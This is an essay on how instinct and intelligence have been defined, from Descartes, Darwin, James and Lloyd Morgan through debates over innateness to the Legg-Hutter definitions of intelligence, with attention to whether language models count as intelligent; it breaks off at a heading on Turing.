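# Defining intelligence and instinct well enough to judge machines

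## The two words and the question asked about machines

People use instinct and intelligence to explain why an animal's behaviour suits its situation. Roughly, an instinct is organised behaviour that an animal performs without having learned it, and intelligence is the ability to deal well with varied and new problems. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers dispute every fuller definition. People now apply both words to machines, and ask whether a program that answers questions or writes software is intelligent or merely carries out responses that its makers built into it. The answer depends on both what the program does and what the words mean.

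A loggerhead turtle hatches at night in the sand of a Florida beach and crawls to the sea, which it has never seen. A woman works out how to open a lock with an unfamiliar mechanism. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold. Most people would attribute the turtle's behaviour to instinct, the woman's to intelligence and the thermostat's to neither, without needing a definition. The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers*, an introductory course, starts from the same observation that people feel they recognise intelligence when they meet it but struggle to define it. These are clear cases, meaning that competent speakers who know the facts agree on them.

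The facts about the turtle support the usual verdict. Biologists call the crawl innate, meaning inborn rather than learned, as in *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*. Hatchlings move toward short-wavelength light and away from tall dark shapes such as dunes, and on an undeveloped beach both cues lead to the water. Street lamps and hotels disrupt this. In *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026) examined 1,048 nests from which hatchlings had emerged between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of them, or 36%, the tracks showed at least five hatchlings straying from the path to the sea, and some ended up on roads and in car parks. The researchers attribute this mainly to artificial light. A turtle that follows the cues into a car park is responding to them just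 as it would on a dark beach.

People disagree about other cases. A bumblebee finds some flowers and over a day or two settles into a regular round of them. In *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees*, Woodgate, Makinson and colleagues (2017) tracked six bees by radar for up to 61 trips each, in a field with five artificial flowers placed so that always flying to the nearest unvisited one would make the round longer than necessary. Among the four bees with enough trips to compare, the average trip fell from about 1,016 metres at the start to 539 metres at the end of the first day, against a possible minimum of 300. Most of the improvement came from less wandering and straighter flight. Only one bee ever flew the shortest round, and no bee's route became completely fixed.

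These bees tended to favour nearby flowers. Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues (2011), in *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes*, had found, however, that after 80 trips in a flight cage with six flowers, bees favoured the shortest routes and almost never just went to the nearest flower. So part of the disagreement is about how bees behave. But suppose biologists settled that, and a simple strategy turned out to be enough to explain the routes, as Meadows (2012), in *Understanding the Flight of the Bumblebee*, suggests it may be. For example, the bee might keep a new route whenever it is better than the old one. One person would say that the bee showed a little intelligence by learning its route and adjusting it. Another would say that the bee followed an inborn rule for adjusting routes. They would agree on every fact and still disagree about which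 word to use, which is what makes a case borderline.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise the same difficulty. A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts a vast body of writing well. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the model can still pick up a pattern from examples in the text a user gives it, which researchers call in-context learning.

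Suppose someone writes a new puzzle and the model solves it. Solving new problems is what people mean by intelligence. But the model has trained on much of the written record, including a great many puzzles, so the answer may have been effectively built in. It's also unclear whether pretraining is more like an education or an inheritance, because the model learned everything it gained from pretraining but had all of it before anyone first used it.

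People disagree still more about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine with broad ability at about the human level. Definitions differ on how broad the ability must be, how high the level and which kinds of ability count. Some researchers have rejected the idea altogether. *What is Intelligence?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Pat Hayes, a former president of the main American society for AI research, who would not predict when human-level AI would arrive because he did not consider the notion meaningful. Others have publicly claimed that AGI has already arrived, and some contracts now depend on the term.

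### How the two words became opposites

People contrasted instinct with intelligence partly because they wanted to keep humans apart from animals. In 1637, René Descartes argued that animals were machines without reason, and he proposed two ways to tell such machines from people even if they looked human. First, the machines could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to them. Second, though they might do several things better than people, they would fail at others, which would show that they acted "not by knowledge, but only by the arrangement of their organs". The question now asked about language models is in this sense an old one, which Descartes asked about both animals and machines.

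Religious naturalists of the nineteenth century sharpened the division. William Paley and William Kirby thought that God had implanted animals' instincts, and that learning had nothing to add to them because God's work was perfect (*The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). In his 1825 essay *On Instinct*, the physician John Mason Good described instinct as the use of definite means to a definite end without the "chain of thought which constitutes reason". His examples included a newborn sucking and a bird building a nest.

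Frédéric Cuvier, who ran the menagerie of the natural history museum in Paris from 1803, tried to distinguish instinct from intelligence by observing animals. Burkhardt (2026), in *Frédéric Cuvier, a pioneer of comparative psychology*, describes how Cuvier gave caged beavers willow branches, straw and earth, and watched them pile the material between the bars and the shutter of the cage, where it was of no use to them. They worked separately, and one had come to the menagerie as a kit and had never seen another beaver build. Cuvier attributed the building to instinct. He had earlier attributed intelligence to a young orangutan who moved a chair to a door, climbed it and worked the latch. Nobody had shown her the sequence. She had put it together from what she already knew about chairs and doors, and Cuvier credited her with the ability to generalise.

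When Cuvier later reprinted his account of the orangutan, he left out the passages on generalising, and in other papers he insisted on an absolute gap between the animal and the human mind. Burkhardt surmises that someone, probably Cuvier's brother Georges, had warned him about the religious and political risks. After Cuvier's death, his friend Pierre Flourens published a digest of his work with both "instinct" and "intelligence" in its title.

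The physician W. P. Alison, whom an 1841 review also titled *On Instinct* quotes with approval, objected to this pairing. He argued that instinct covers only part of what animals do and also part of what human minds do. On his view, a single creature has both instinct and intelligence, so calling an animal instinctive doesn't show whether any particular thing it does is instinctive.

### Four contrasts under one heading

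The opposition between instinct and intelligence combines four separate contrasts. Behaviour may be inherited or learned. It may be rigid (running the same course whatever happens) or flexible. It may be blind (serving an end the animal does not have in mind) or purposeful. The ability behind it may be narrow (good for one job) or general. The table gives a rough verdict for each of the five cases.

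| Case | Inherited or learned | Rigid or flexible | Blind or purposeful | Narrow or general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle hatchling | Inherited | Rigid | Blind | Narrow |
| Thermostat | Built in by a designer | Rigid | Blind, though it holds to a set temperature | Narrow |
| Bee on its round | Route learned, ability to learn routes inherited | Flexible | Disputed | Narrow |
| Language model with a new puzzle | Learned, but before use | Flexible | Disputed | Broad, how broad is disputed |
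| Person with a new problem | Solution worked out, ability partly inherited | Flexible | Purposeful | General |

The hatchling falls on the instinct side of every contrast and the person on the intelligence side of nearly all of them, so nobody needs a definition to classify either. The bee and the language model each fall on the instinct side of some contrasts and the intelligence side of others, so a verdict on them depends on which contrast the speaker cares about.

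A behaviour can fit instinct on one contrast and intelligence on another. A commuter who means to go to the dentist but drives to the office instead is acting on something learned but quite rigid. Water fleas inherit a response that depends on circumstances, growing armour only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, required an instinct to be narrow as well as inborn. He kept the word for inherited knowledge "of a very definite kind". He agreed that animals also inherit general abilities, such as the ability to imitate, but would not call those instincts.

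Psychologists have often shifted from one contrast to another without noticing. Luther Lee Bernard complained in 1921 that writers on instinct would mean only that an act was automatic, then imply that it was inherited. In 1919, Knight Dunlap had found a worse example in a writer who grouped various kinds of fighting under a "pugnacious instinct" and then concluded that war was inevitable, although the grouping did not show that the behaviour was fixed.

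Showing that a program's ability was in place before anyone used it does not show that the ability is rigid or narrow. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* separates three things that biologists have meant by instinct: behaviour that is independent of experience, behaviour that is stereotyped, and behaviour that related species share. It holds that the three tend to occur together in animals, which gives people some reason to infer one from another. But a tendency is a poor guide to a single case. According to *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, even in human psychology it is highly unreliable to infer that a trait is innate because it is an adaptation, and then that it does not depend on learning because it is innate. There is less reason to infer one property from another in machines, because whatever ties these properties together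 in animals has to do with how animals evolve and develop.

Consciousness is a separate subject from instinct and intelligence, though the contrast between blind and purposeful tempts people to bring it in. A system is conscious if it has experiences, and it has moral status if its treatment matters for its own sake. Intelligence and feeling might occur separately, as in a stupid animal that suffers or a machine that solves every problem it is set but feels nothing. MIRI keeps intelligence apart from consciousness on the ground that intelligence concerns performance, which outsiders can measure, and that consciousness already has its own word. Some philosophers would resist this separation because they doubt that anything could understand a problem without experience. The questions are still different even if their answers turn out to be connected, and only instinct and intelligence are at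 issue here.

### What a definition is for

MIRI uses self-driving cars to argue that a definition isn't necessary. People have used the phrase loosely since the 1930s, and engineers made progress even though it has never been clear whether it covers a car that follows a buried cable, or one that can finish a desert course but could not cope with a city. A definition does seem unnecessary for building something, but it matters more once somebody announces that the thing now exists, because the listener has to know what would count.

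Definitions also serve different purposes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains. A dictionary reports usage and gives a newcomer enough to start using the word. For intelligence, this is of limited help. A single web search reported in the Open University's course turned up ten or more competing definitions, many of which rely on terms such as "comprehend" and "reason" that are about as vague as "intelligence" itself.

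Philosophers usually also want a definition to state conditions that are individually necessary (nothing counts without meeting each one) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all counts). Such a definition must still match how people use the word, so one good counterexample refutes it. A stipulation assigns a meaning without having to match existing usage. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", a made-up word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that raimexes are not really rational, because the word was given that meaning. Similarly, a company may stipulate that a program is "intelligent" if it scores 80% on a certain test. The company can't be mistaken about that, but it has said nothing about intelligence in anyone else's sense.

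Explication, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, lies between these. It replaces an everyday concept with a more exact one made for a stated purpose, keeping the important uses of the old word but not necessarily the rest. Carnap's example was the concept of fish, which in ordinary speech once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that excluded them because they found it more useful. Carnap wanted an explication to be exact, similar enough to the old concept, fruitful in further inquiry and, other things equal, simple. All four are matters of degree, and one word may have several good explications for different purposes. The engineer James Albus was asking for an explication when he asked for a definition of intelligence that would cover everything from the thermostat to the most sophisticated computer. Denying that a thermostat has any intelligence does not refute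 him, because he was not describing how people ordinarily use the word.

Peter Strawson objected that to explicate a concept is to change the subject. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the looseness of ordinary words, and that any such problem that disappears when stated precisely was never real. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, describes the exchange. Carnap seems to have the stronger case in zoology. Strawson's objection is stronger when the new concept has the prestige of the old word, as when a developer defines AGI by some measurable threshold, meets it, and lets the public understand the term in its everyday sense.

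A minimal definition is the shortest set of conditions that admits every clear case and excludes every clear non-case. Each condition must exclude something that the others admit. "Instinct is unlearned behaviour" admits too much, because it includes the knee jerk, which people call a reflex. Requiring that the behaviour also be complex and present at birth excludes the knee jerk, but the definition then admits too little, because it leaves out the beaver's building, which no beaver does on the day it is born. Even a definition that passes this test does not by itself settle the borderline cases, and theories of vagueness differ on whether anything could.

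People applying the test may agree on the definition but disagree about the facts of a case. Wallace denied that birds build nests by instinct, yet he defined instinct much as his opponents did, as the capacity to perform some complex act without teaching or experience. He thought that young birds had more chances to learn than anyone had noticed.

The other caution, which matters more for machines, is that a definition can fit every existing case and still fail on a possible one. For nearly four centuries Descartes's language test had no actual counterexample, because only people could hold a conversation on any subject. He thought one could not even imagine a machine that did so. Language models now do something that looks very much like it, so anyone who still uses the test must either accept that they have reason or explain what the test left out.

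## Attempts to define instinct

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection had to explain instincts, but he did not think he had to define them. "I will not attempt any definition of instinct," he wrote in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Darwin Online's *Instinct*, which prints the chapter with the variants from all six editions, shows that he never changed the sentence. He said that the term covers several distinct mental actions, but that everyone understands what it means to say that cuckoos migrate or leave their eggs with other birds by instinct.

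Darwin described how people use the word "instinct" rather than defining it. They usually call an action instinctive if a human would need experience to perform it but an animal, especially a very young one, performs it without any. Many individuals also perform it in the same way, without knowing its purpose. Darwin cautioned that none of these marks is universal. Borrowing a phrase from the naturalist Pierre Huber, he wrote that "a little dose" of judgment or reason often comes into play, even in animals low in the scale of nature.

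Huber had also found rigid behaviour in a caterpillar that builds a complicated hammock in stages. When he took a caterpillar that had finished the sixth stage and put it into a hammock finished only to the third, it did the fourth, fifth and sixth stages again. But when he moved a caterpillar from a third-stage hammock to a sixth-stage one, it seemed forced to start from where it had left off, and tried to redo the work that was already finished.

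Darwin compared the caterpillar to a person who is interrupted while singing a learned song and has to go back to continue. He concluded that instinct resembles habit in the frame of mind that accompanies the act, but not in its origin. If he was right, an observer who watches an animal perform a fixed sequence of actions cannot tell whether the sequence is an instinct or a habit without also knowing how the animal acquired it.

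### Acts without foresight

William James gave what he presented as the usual definition of instinct in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). An animal acts from instinct when it does something that serves an end without foreseeing that end or having been trained in the act. A silkworm's spinning fits this definition well, since the cocoon protects an animal that has never seen one. James's 1887 essay *What Is An Instinct?* opens with the same definition.

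James warned against naming instincts after their purposes. Saying that a cat has an instinct of self-preservation implies that it obeys an abstraction it has almost certainly never formed. The cat chases a mouse, retreats from a dog and pulls its feet out of water because a particular sight or sensation sets off each response. James borrowed another example from the German writer G. H. Schneider, who broke down the hamster's habit of storing corn into three impulses, none of which requires any thought of winter. The sight of an ear of corn makes the hamster strip it, full cheek pouches make it hurry home, and the sight of the store makes it empty its cheeks.

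On James's account, instincts work just as reflexes do, and he thought that whether to call sneezing or blushing an instinct was merely a matter of terminology. His definition is therefore too broad for anyone who wants to distinguish instincts from reflexes, because it also covers a sneeze, which clears the nose without foresight or education.

Requiring that an instinctive act lack foresight causes a different problem. James pointed out that such an act must stop being blind once an animal with memory has repeated it. An insect that lays her eggs where she will never see them hatch always acts blindly, but a hen that has already hatched a brood can hardly sit on her second nest without some expectation of chicks. (James inferred this from the hen's memory and offered no test of what she expects.) If lack of foresight is a necessary condition, the hen's first sitting is instinctive and her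 second is not, although she does the same thing for apparently the same reason. James preferred to say that the original impulse remains and an expectation now strengthens it. Expectation can also work against an impulse, as when a rat that once escaped from a trap refuses the bait.

James used the same idea to explain why humans seem to have so few instincts when, in his view, they have more than any other animal. Most worms are not on hooks, so the crude rule of biting at every worm serves a fish well enough. Higher animals have contrary impulses toward the same thing, such as greed and suspicion, and small differences in the situation determine which one they act on. Such an animal appears to hesitate and choose because its instincts "block each other's path". James thought that reason cannot stop an impulse by itself, but that it can make an inference that excites an opposing impulse.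 He therefore saw no real antagonism between instinct and reason.

This is a good argument against treating flexible behaviour as proof that instinct is absent, but it also makes claims about instinct hard to refute. If a man runs from a stranger, a psychologist can say he has an instinct of timidity, and if he hesitates, that he has an instinct of curiosity as well. To support either claim, the psychologist needs separate evidence of each impulse, for example from situations that would set off only one of them. Many writers who followed James did not look for such evidence.

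### Learning as the sign of a mind

George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, arranged behaviour on a scale in *Animal Intelligence* (1882). The reflex is at the bottom, an adaptive movement that the inherited nervous system produces without any mind. He defined instinct as reflex action with consciousness added. The animal acts before it has had any experience and need not know how the act serves its end, and all members of the species do the same in the same circumstances. An animal uses reason, which Romanes also called intelligence, when it intentionally fits means to ends and knows how the means lead to the ends.

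Nobody can observe an animal's consciousness, so Romanes needed an outward sign of it. In *Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind*, an excerpt from the book, he proposed asking whether the organism learns from its own experience to make new adjustments or change old ones. If it does, he argued, the change cannot be mere reflex, because heredity could not have provided in advance for alterations to its own machinery during one animal's life. Movements that look purposeful are not enough, since a man whose broken back has cut the connection between his brain and his legs will still draw his feet away from a pinch, though he feels nothing.

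That last step is doubtful, because heredity can supply a rule for making changes even though it cannot specify in advance the particular change an animal will make. If bumblebees keep a new route whenever it is better than the old one, they are following such a rule. They would pass Romanes's test even though each adjustment follows from inherited machinery and the bee's experience so far.

The test is also hard to reconcile with his own scale. Romanes counted instinct as mental, but an instinct that an animal performs perfectly the first time involves no learning and so provides no evidence of a mind. He could answer that the animal shows its mind by learning something else. He also limited the inquiry to living organisms from the outset, and said he did not regard a flowing river or blowing wind as signs of mind, partly because they were too unlike his own organism. A machine that learned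 from experience would therefore still fail by his rules because it is not alive.

### Two factors or one function

In the summer of 1910, the Aristotelian Society, the British Psychological Society and the Mind Association held a joint symposium in London on instinct and intelligence. The *British Journal of Psychology* published the papers that October. *Instinct and Intelligence* (Jones, 1912), a notice for a psychoanalytic journal, lists the contributors as Charles Myers, Conwy Lloyd Morgan, Wildon Carr, G. F. Stout and William McDougall. They did not agree on what the two words meant, as Lloyd Morgan later acknowledged in *Instinct and Experience* (1912).

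Lloyd Morgan defined instinctive behaviour by four features. It is independent of prior experience on its first occurrence. It tends to the well-being of the individual and the preservation of the race. All members of a more or less restricted group of animals perform it in a similar way, and experience may modify it later. The words "on its first occurrence" cover James's hen, whose second sitting can involve foresight without making her first any less instinctive.

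He tested the definition on a young moorhen that he had hatched in an incubator. For about nine weeks he tried to make it dive, by coaxing it and by frightening it, but it never did. Then a puppy came barking down to the bank of a Yorkshire stream and lunged at the bird. The moorhen dived at once and came up under the overhanging bank with only its head showing. On this first dive, its form was exactly that of any other moorhen. It had practised swimming for two months, but it had not practised the different posture, leg stroke and change in breathing that diving involves.

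In *Instinct and intelligence*, Myers (1910) disagreed with Lloyd Morgan and called the separation of instinct from intelligence "a purely artificial abstraction", a phrase Lloyd Morgan quotes. He thought they were a single process seen from two standpoints. Even an instinctive act appears to the animal, however imperfectly, to be aimed at something, and even an intelligent act looks to some extent mechanical to an outside observer. Myers argued that instinct and intelligence do not have separate nervous apparatus and are one psychological function, which he called "instinct-intelligence".

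Lloyd Morgan agreed with much of this. He accepted that the moorhen's dive drew on its experience of swimming and wrote that in a bird of that age "instinct and intelligence co-operate". But he held that an observer can distinguish the two factors by analysis. He attributed the form of the dive to heredity, which had built the bird's nervous system. He considered behaviour intelligent to the extent that expectations from earlier experience guided it, as when a chick stops pecking at ladybirds after picking one up once or twice. He also assigned the two factors to different parts of the brain, with instinctive coordination in the lower centres and intelligent guidance in the cortex. This was a hypothesis, and he admitted that he did not know whether a bird without its cerebral hemispheres would have dived.

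The two factors can be distinct even if Lloyd Morgan's anatomy is wrong. If two moorhens have the same history except that one has dived before, any difference between their dives comes from that experience, even if a single mechanism produces both dives. So Myers was right that nobody can sort whole performances into purely instinctive and purely intelligent ones, but that doesn't rule out finding out what experience contributed to them.

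Finding out whether a behaviour is instinctive requires careful control of what the animal has experienced. Lloyd Morgan made an early attempt at this with domestic chicks. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he describes taking eggs from the hen two or three days before they were due to hatch and moving them to an incubator, so that no parent could help the chicks seize and swallow food. This excluded teaching by the hen, but not the chicks' own practice or anything that happened to them inside the egg.

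Henri Bergson, in *Creative Evolution* (1907), also denied that instinct or intelligence occurs in pure form. He thought they were two of the directions life had taken from a common origin, with instinct developing furthest in insects and intelligence in humans. Because of this origin, he thought, each always keeps some trace of the other. He still held that they differ in kind. Instinct uses tools that are part of an animal's body, and intelligence makes tools out of other things. He therefore agreed with Myers that actual behaviour is mixed, but with Lloyd Morgan that the mixture contains two distinct things.

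### The reaction against instinct

Some psychologists used instinct to explain nearly everything. William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), called innate tendencies the essential springs of all thought and action, whether individual or collective. He listed instincts such as flight, pugnacity and curiosity, and paired each with an emotion. Other writers made their own lists.

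In *Instinct* (1924), the sociologist Luther Lee Bernard counted the instincts that writers had claimed and found thousands. The count shows that writers had no shared rule for deciding whether there was one instinct, two or none. It doesn't show that instincts don't exist, because animals might have thousands of them, and James had thought the number was enormous. Bernard did not deny that instincts exist. He looked for them in inherited organisation, especially in the nervous system, and treated habits as their acquired counterpart.

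In his 1919 article "Are There Any Instincts?", Knight Dunlap accepted that animals make unlearned responses. He objected to grouping these responses by purpose, as with the "pugnacious instinct", and then treating the group as a force that drives the behaviour. A psychologist who groups movements under "fighting" has chosen a convenient heading, and another could group the same movements differently.

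Naming an instinct often explains nothing, because the behaviour is the only evidence for the instinct. A psychologist might say that people gather in crowds because they have a gregarious instinct, then cite the crowds as evidence of that instinct. This doesn't predict when people will gather or identify what prompts them to. Schneider's account of the hamster is better because it identifies the stimulus for each step, so anyone can check whether a hamster with empty cheeks hurries home.

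The word "instinct" is sometimes informative. Saying that the moorhen dived by instinct means that it had not learned the dive, and someone could refute that by finding that the bird had practised. But even if the claim is true, it only rules out learning as the source of the dive. It leaves open how the bird's nervous system produces the dive and how that nervous system develops.

J. R. Kantor tried to keep the word useful by narrowing it. *A Functional Interpretation of Human Instincts* (1920) defines an instinct as a "comparatively simple and direct response" to a specific object or condition, and calls the more complex reactions that develop from instincts "instinctive conduct". This definition would rule out explaining war by an instinct. But it would also exclude some of the clearest cases of instinct, such as the beaver's building, unless they turn out to be chains of simple responses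 like the hamster's food storing.

### Seven meanings of "innate"

Later biologists and philosophers argued less about instinct and more about the word "innate", which can apply to an organ or a belief as well as to behaviour. Any definition of instinct as unlearned or inherited behaviour relies on some idea of innateness. Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson reviewed more than two dozen proposed definitions of "innate" in *Innateness and the Sciences* (2006) and found none entirely satisfactory. Seven of the main candidates follow, each of which either includes something people would not call innate or excludes something they would.

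Requiring an instinct to be present at birth, as the word "inborn" suggests, would exclude what develops later. The moorhen first dived at nine weeks, and boys do not grow beards until puberty. The requirement would also let in preferences that seem to be learned. Newborn babies prefer their mother's voice to another woman's, and psychologists generally attribute this to their having heard it in the womb.

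Defining innate traits as those that are **not learned** wrongly includes suntans, which are neither learned nor innate. Limiting the definition to psychological traits avoids this problem, but it then depends on what counts as learning. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, an article by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, poses a dilemma. If "learning" covers only a few processes, such as instruction and association, many traits that vary between people and respond to their circumstances count as unlearned and therefore innate. If it covers every case in which an individual extracts information from its surroundings as it develops, many universal and stable traits count as learned, such as normal sight in mammals, which needs visual input early in life to develop.

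**Genetically caused.** Genes contribute to everything an organism does, including reading, so "genetically caused" has to mean something narrower. One suggestion is that a trait is genetically caused if genes explain the differences in it between individuals. The philosopher Ned Block gave the counterexample of earrings. When only women wore them, whether someone did depended almost entirely on a genetic difference, sex. Conversely, most differences in the number of people's fingers result from accidents, though having five on each hand is a clear example of an innate trait.

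The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had a better definition, in which a trait is innate if the information that fits it to the world comes from the genes. Shea illustrates the idea with the purple-throated carib, a Caribbean hummingbird. Males develop short straight bills that match one species of flower, and females longer curved bills that match another. The match arose because selection favoured birds whose genes led to bills of the right shape, not because contact with the flower shapes the bill as the bird grows. But humans also rely on information that earlier generations accumulated and passed on through culture, and which no individual could have discovered alone. Asking whether information came from the genes or from the individual's own investigation therefore leaves out much of human behaviour.

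Being **species-typical** is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trait to be innate. Practically everyone believes that water is wet, but they all learned it by touching water. Some people are colour-blind from birth, which is innate, but most people are not colour-blind.

**An adaptation.** Not every innate trait is an adaptation. Inborn diseases are innate, but nobody thinks that natural selection favoured them for their effects. Some adaptations also depend on learning, and Shea mentions the human abilities to process food, make tools and cooperate in a hunt. Natural selection acts on the finished ability, even if a child needs a long apprenticeship to acquire it. Nor does an adaptation have to be narrow. Shea cites the biologist Eva Jablonka's comparison of human cognition to a hand, which is highly adapted but not to any one task.

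The philosopher André Ariew explains innateness as canalisation, or developmental robustness. A trait is canalised if it develops in much the same way across a range of environments, so a trait can be more or less innate. The belief that water is wet is a difficulty for this account, because it develops wherever there is water, although people learn it. Some traits that people would call innate also depend on the environment in ordinary ways. Normal human skin, for example, needs vitamin C from the diet.

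Ariew can reply that a trait must be robust against something in particular. A person who never encountered water would not form the belief about it, whereas the moorhen could dive without practice. This helps, but the definition then has to specify which changes in the environment matter. If they are the ones that would remove any chance to learn the trait, the definition again amounts to "not learned" and has the same problems.

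**Psychologically primitive.** Fiona Cowie and Richard Samuels have proposed that a trait is innate if psychology cannot explain how anyone acquires it and biology must. Samuels saw that this would make Latin innate in someone who acquired it by swallowing a pill, because no psychological process would be involved, so he also required that people acquire the trait in the normal course of development. That excludes the pill, but it also seems to exclude inborn mental disorders, unless "normal" means normal for someone with those genes. The definition would also make a general ability to learn from experience innate, since learning cannot explain how the first ability to learn arose, yet few people would call that ability an instinct.

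Experiments on how people see shapes bear on the last two candidates. A disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent, because people interpret the shading as if light came from above. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (Colombo, 2017) examines whether this assumption is innate. In an early experiment, chickens kept in cages lit from below still behaved as though light came from above, which suggests that the assumption is robust in chickens.

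The assumption that light comes from overhead seems less fixed in humans. After adults judged bumps and dents that seemed to be lit from the side while feeling the shapes, their assumption shifted toward that side. In a study of children aged 4 to 12, the younger ones relied on the assumption much less. Colombo concludes that it is not robust in humans. The results for children support this better than those for adults, because a trait can develop in every environment and still change with later training. He also thinks the assumption is probably not primitive, because people use it in several different visual tasks. Light mostly comes from overhead, so a general ability to pick up regularities could also have produced the assumption.

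### A cluster instead of a definition

In *Innateness as a Natural Cognitive Kind* (2016), Muhammad Ali Khalidi accepts the counterexamples but denies that they undermine the concept. He argues that the properties associated with innateness tend to occur together, at least in the matters cognitive scientists study, and that the causal links between them are strong enough to support inferences from one to another. No single property is necessary on this view. A biologist who finds that a behaviour appears without learning has some reason to expect that it's also typical of the species and hard to disrupt, and will usually be right. Many useful concepts in biology have exceptions of this sort.

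This seems a sound defence of the form of the concept, but whether the properties do occur together is a factual question, and the answer may differ between groups of animals. Shea agrees that occasional exceptions would be harmless and that "innate" may work well enough in other parts of biology. He objects to its use in human psychology, where the properties often don't occur together because so many adaptations depend on learning and culture. Mameli and Bateson, in *An Evaluation of the Concept of Innateness* (2011), compare the word to "jade", which people thought named one mineral until chemists found that it named two. Researchers who say "innate" may similarly be referring to several different properties.

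Shea would replace the concept with what he calls inherited representation. He asks where the information that fits a trait to its surroundings came from. In the hummingbird, it came from selection on genes. Shea argues that genes do more than correlate with such outcomes, because the system that copies and reads DNA has evolved to pass traits on. Genes can therefore misrepresent the world, just as a bee's dance can send other bees to a place without nectar. Culture can also carry such inherited information. This account lets a researcher say how much of a behaviour's fit comes from selection and how much from learning without first deciding whether the whole behaviour is innate, but it does not determine which behaviours to call instincts.

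The table applies the seven candidates to four behaviours. Three have already been described, and the fourth is how a sand wasp stocks her nests with caterpillars. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* treats this behaviour as innate throughout, with learning limited to finding her way around. The entries are rough judgements, and "genetically caused" is used in Lorenz's sense. The candidates mostly give the same result for the wasp and the moorhen, but different results for the two human cases.

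| Candidate | Wasp stocking her nests | Moorhen's first dive | Human assumption that light comes from above | Human skill at preparing food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present at birth | No | No, though some chicks dive at a day old | Apparently not at full strength | No |
| Not learned | Yes, apart from local landmarks | Yes, apart from practice at swimming | Probably learned | No |
| Genetically caused | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partly, with much from culture |
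| Species-typical | Yes | Yes | Yes | The skill is, the methods are not |
| An adaptation | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, on Shea's view |
| Developmentally robust | Yes, as far as anyone knows | In form, though not in timing | Apparently not | No |
| Psychologically primitive | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |

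## Attempts to define intelligence

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists what they thought intelligence was and how best to measure it. The question had practical importance because the US Army had tested about 1.7 million men during the First World War, and schools were starting to test children in large numbers. Fourteen psychologists replied but did not agree on a definition.

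*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reprints many of the proposed definitions. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, Rudolf Pintner as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations, and Walter Dearborn as the capacity to learn or profit by experience. These definitions cover different cases. Cuvier's orangutan, who moved a chair to reach a latch, meets Pintner's definition but perhaps not Terman's. Dearborn's includes even a sea slug, which learns to stop flinching from a harmless touch. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity", which covers what someone could still learn but not what they can already do.

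Louis Thurstone defined intelligence by its relation to instinct. An intelligent creature can hold back an instinctive response, revise it by imagining how alternatives would turn out, and then act on the revised version to its own advantage as a social animal. For example, a child who wants a biscuit from a high shelf stops reaching, imagines standing on a chair, and goes to fetch one. By this definition, intelligence requires instinct because there must be an impulse to revise. A machine without impulses could therefore not be intelligent, however many problems it solved, unless something else could take their place, such as a draft answer that it then rejects.

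Edwin Boring wrote in the *New Republic* in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point. Psychologists could measure something before they agreed on what it was, and he expected later research to extend the definition.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and their scores predict school results fairly well. So a person's score helps predict how they will do on tasks that were not on the test. But psychologists learned this by studying people, and it may not hold for a machine. Vocabulary is one of the best single guides to a person's overall score, yet a program that contained only a dictionary could get full marks on a vocabulary test and be unable to do anything else.

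Boring's definition also gives no way to decide which tests are intelligence tests. Early testers chose their questions partly by checking that children whom teachers considered bright did better on them, so they were relying on the everyday idea of intelligence from the start. Hans Eysenck later distinguished the biological basis of mental ability, the way it shows in everyday behaviour, and performance on tests. Boring's definition covers only the last. A machine's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, likewise shows only how it performs on those tasks until someone finds out what else machines with that score can do.

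### What the definitions have in common

Legg and Hutter collected 71 definitions of intelligence: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers. They concluded that many of these definitions share three features, though the wording differs. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it helps the agent succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and also stated this definition mathematically.

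Definitions of intelligence differ by source in how often they mention learning and goals. Most of the 18 definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources use the word "learn" or "learning", and none mentions goals. Among the 18 from AI researchers, nine mention goals and only two mention learning.

Legg and Hutter consider learning implicit in their definition because it enables an agent to succeed in many environments. That is reasonable for animals, which have to learn a great deal about their surroundings. But a system might have so much knowledge built in that it could succeed widely without learning. Most of the dictionary definitions would then classify the system differently from most of the AI researchers' definitions.

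Many of the definitions also rely on words such as "understand", which are as disputed for machines as "intelligent" is. The mathematician Alan Turing tried to avoid this problem by looking at how people judge a machine.

### Turing on the judge and the game

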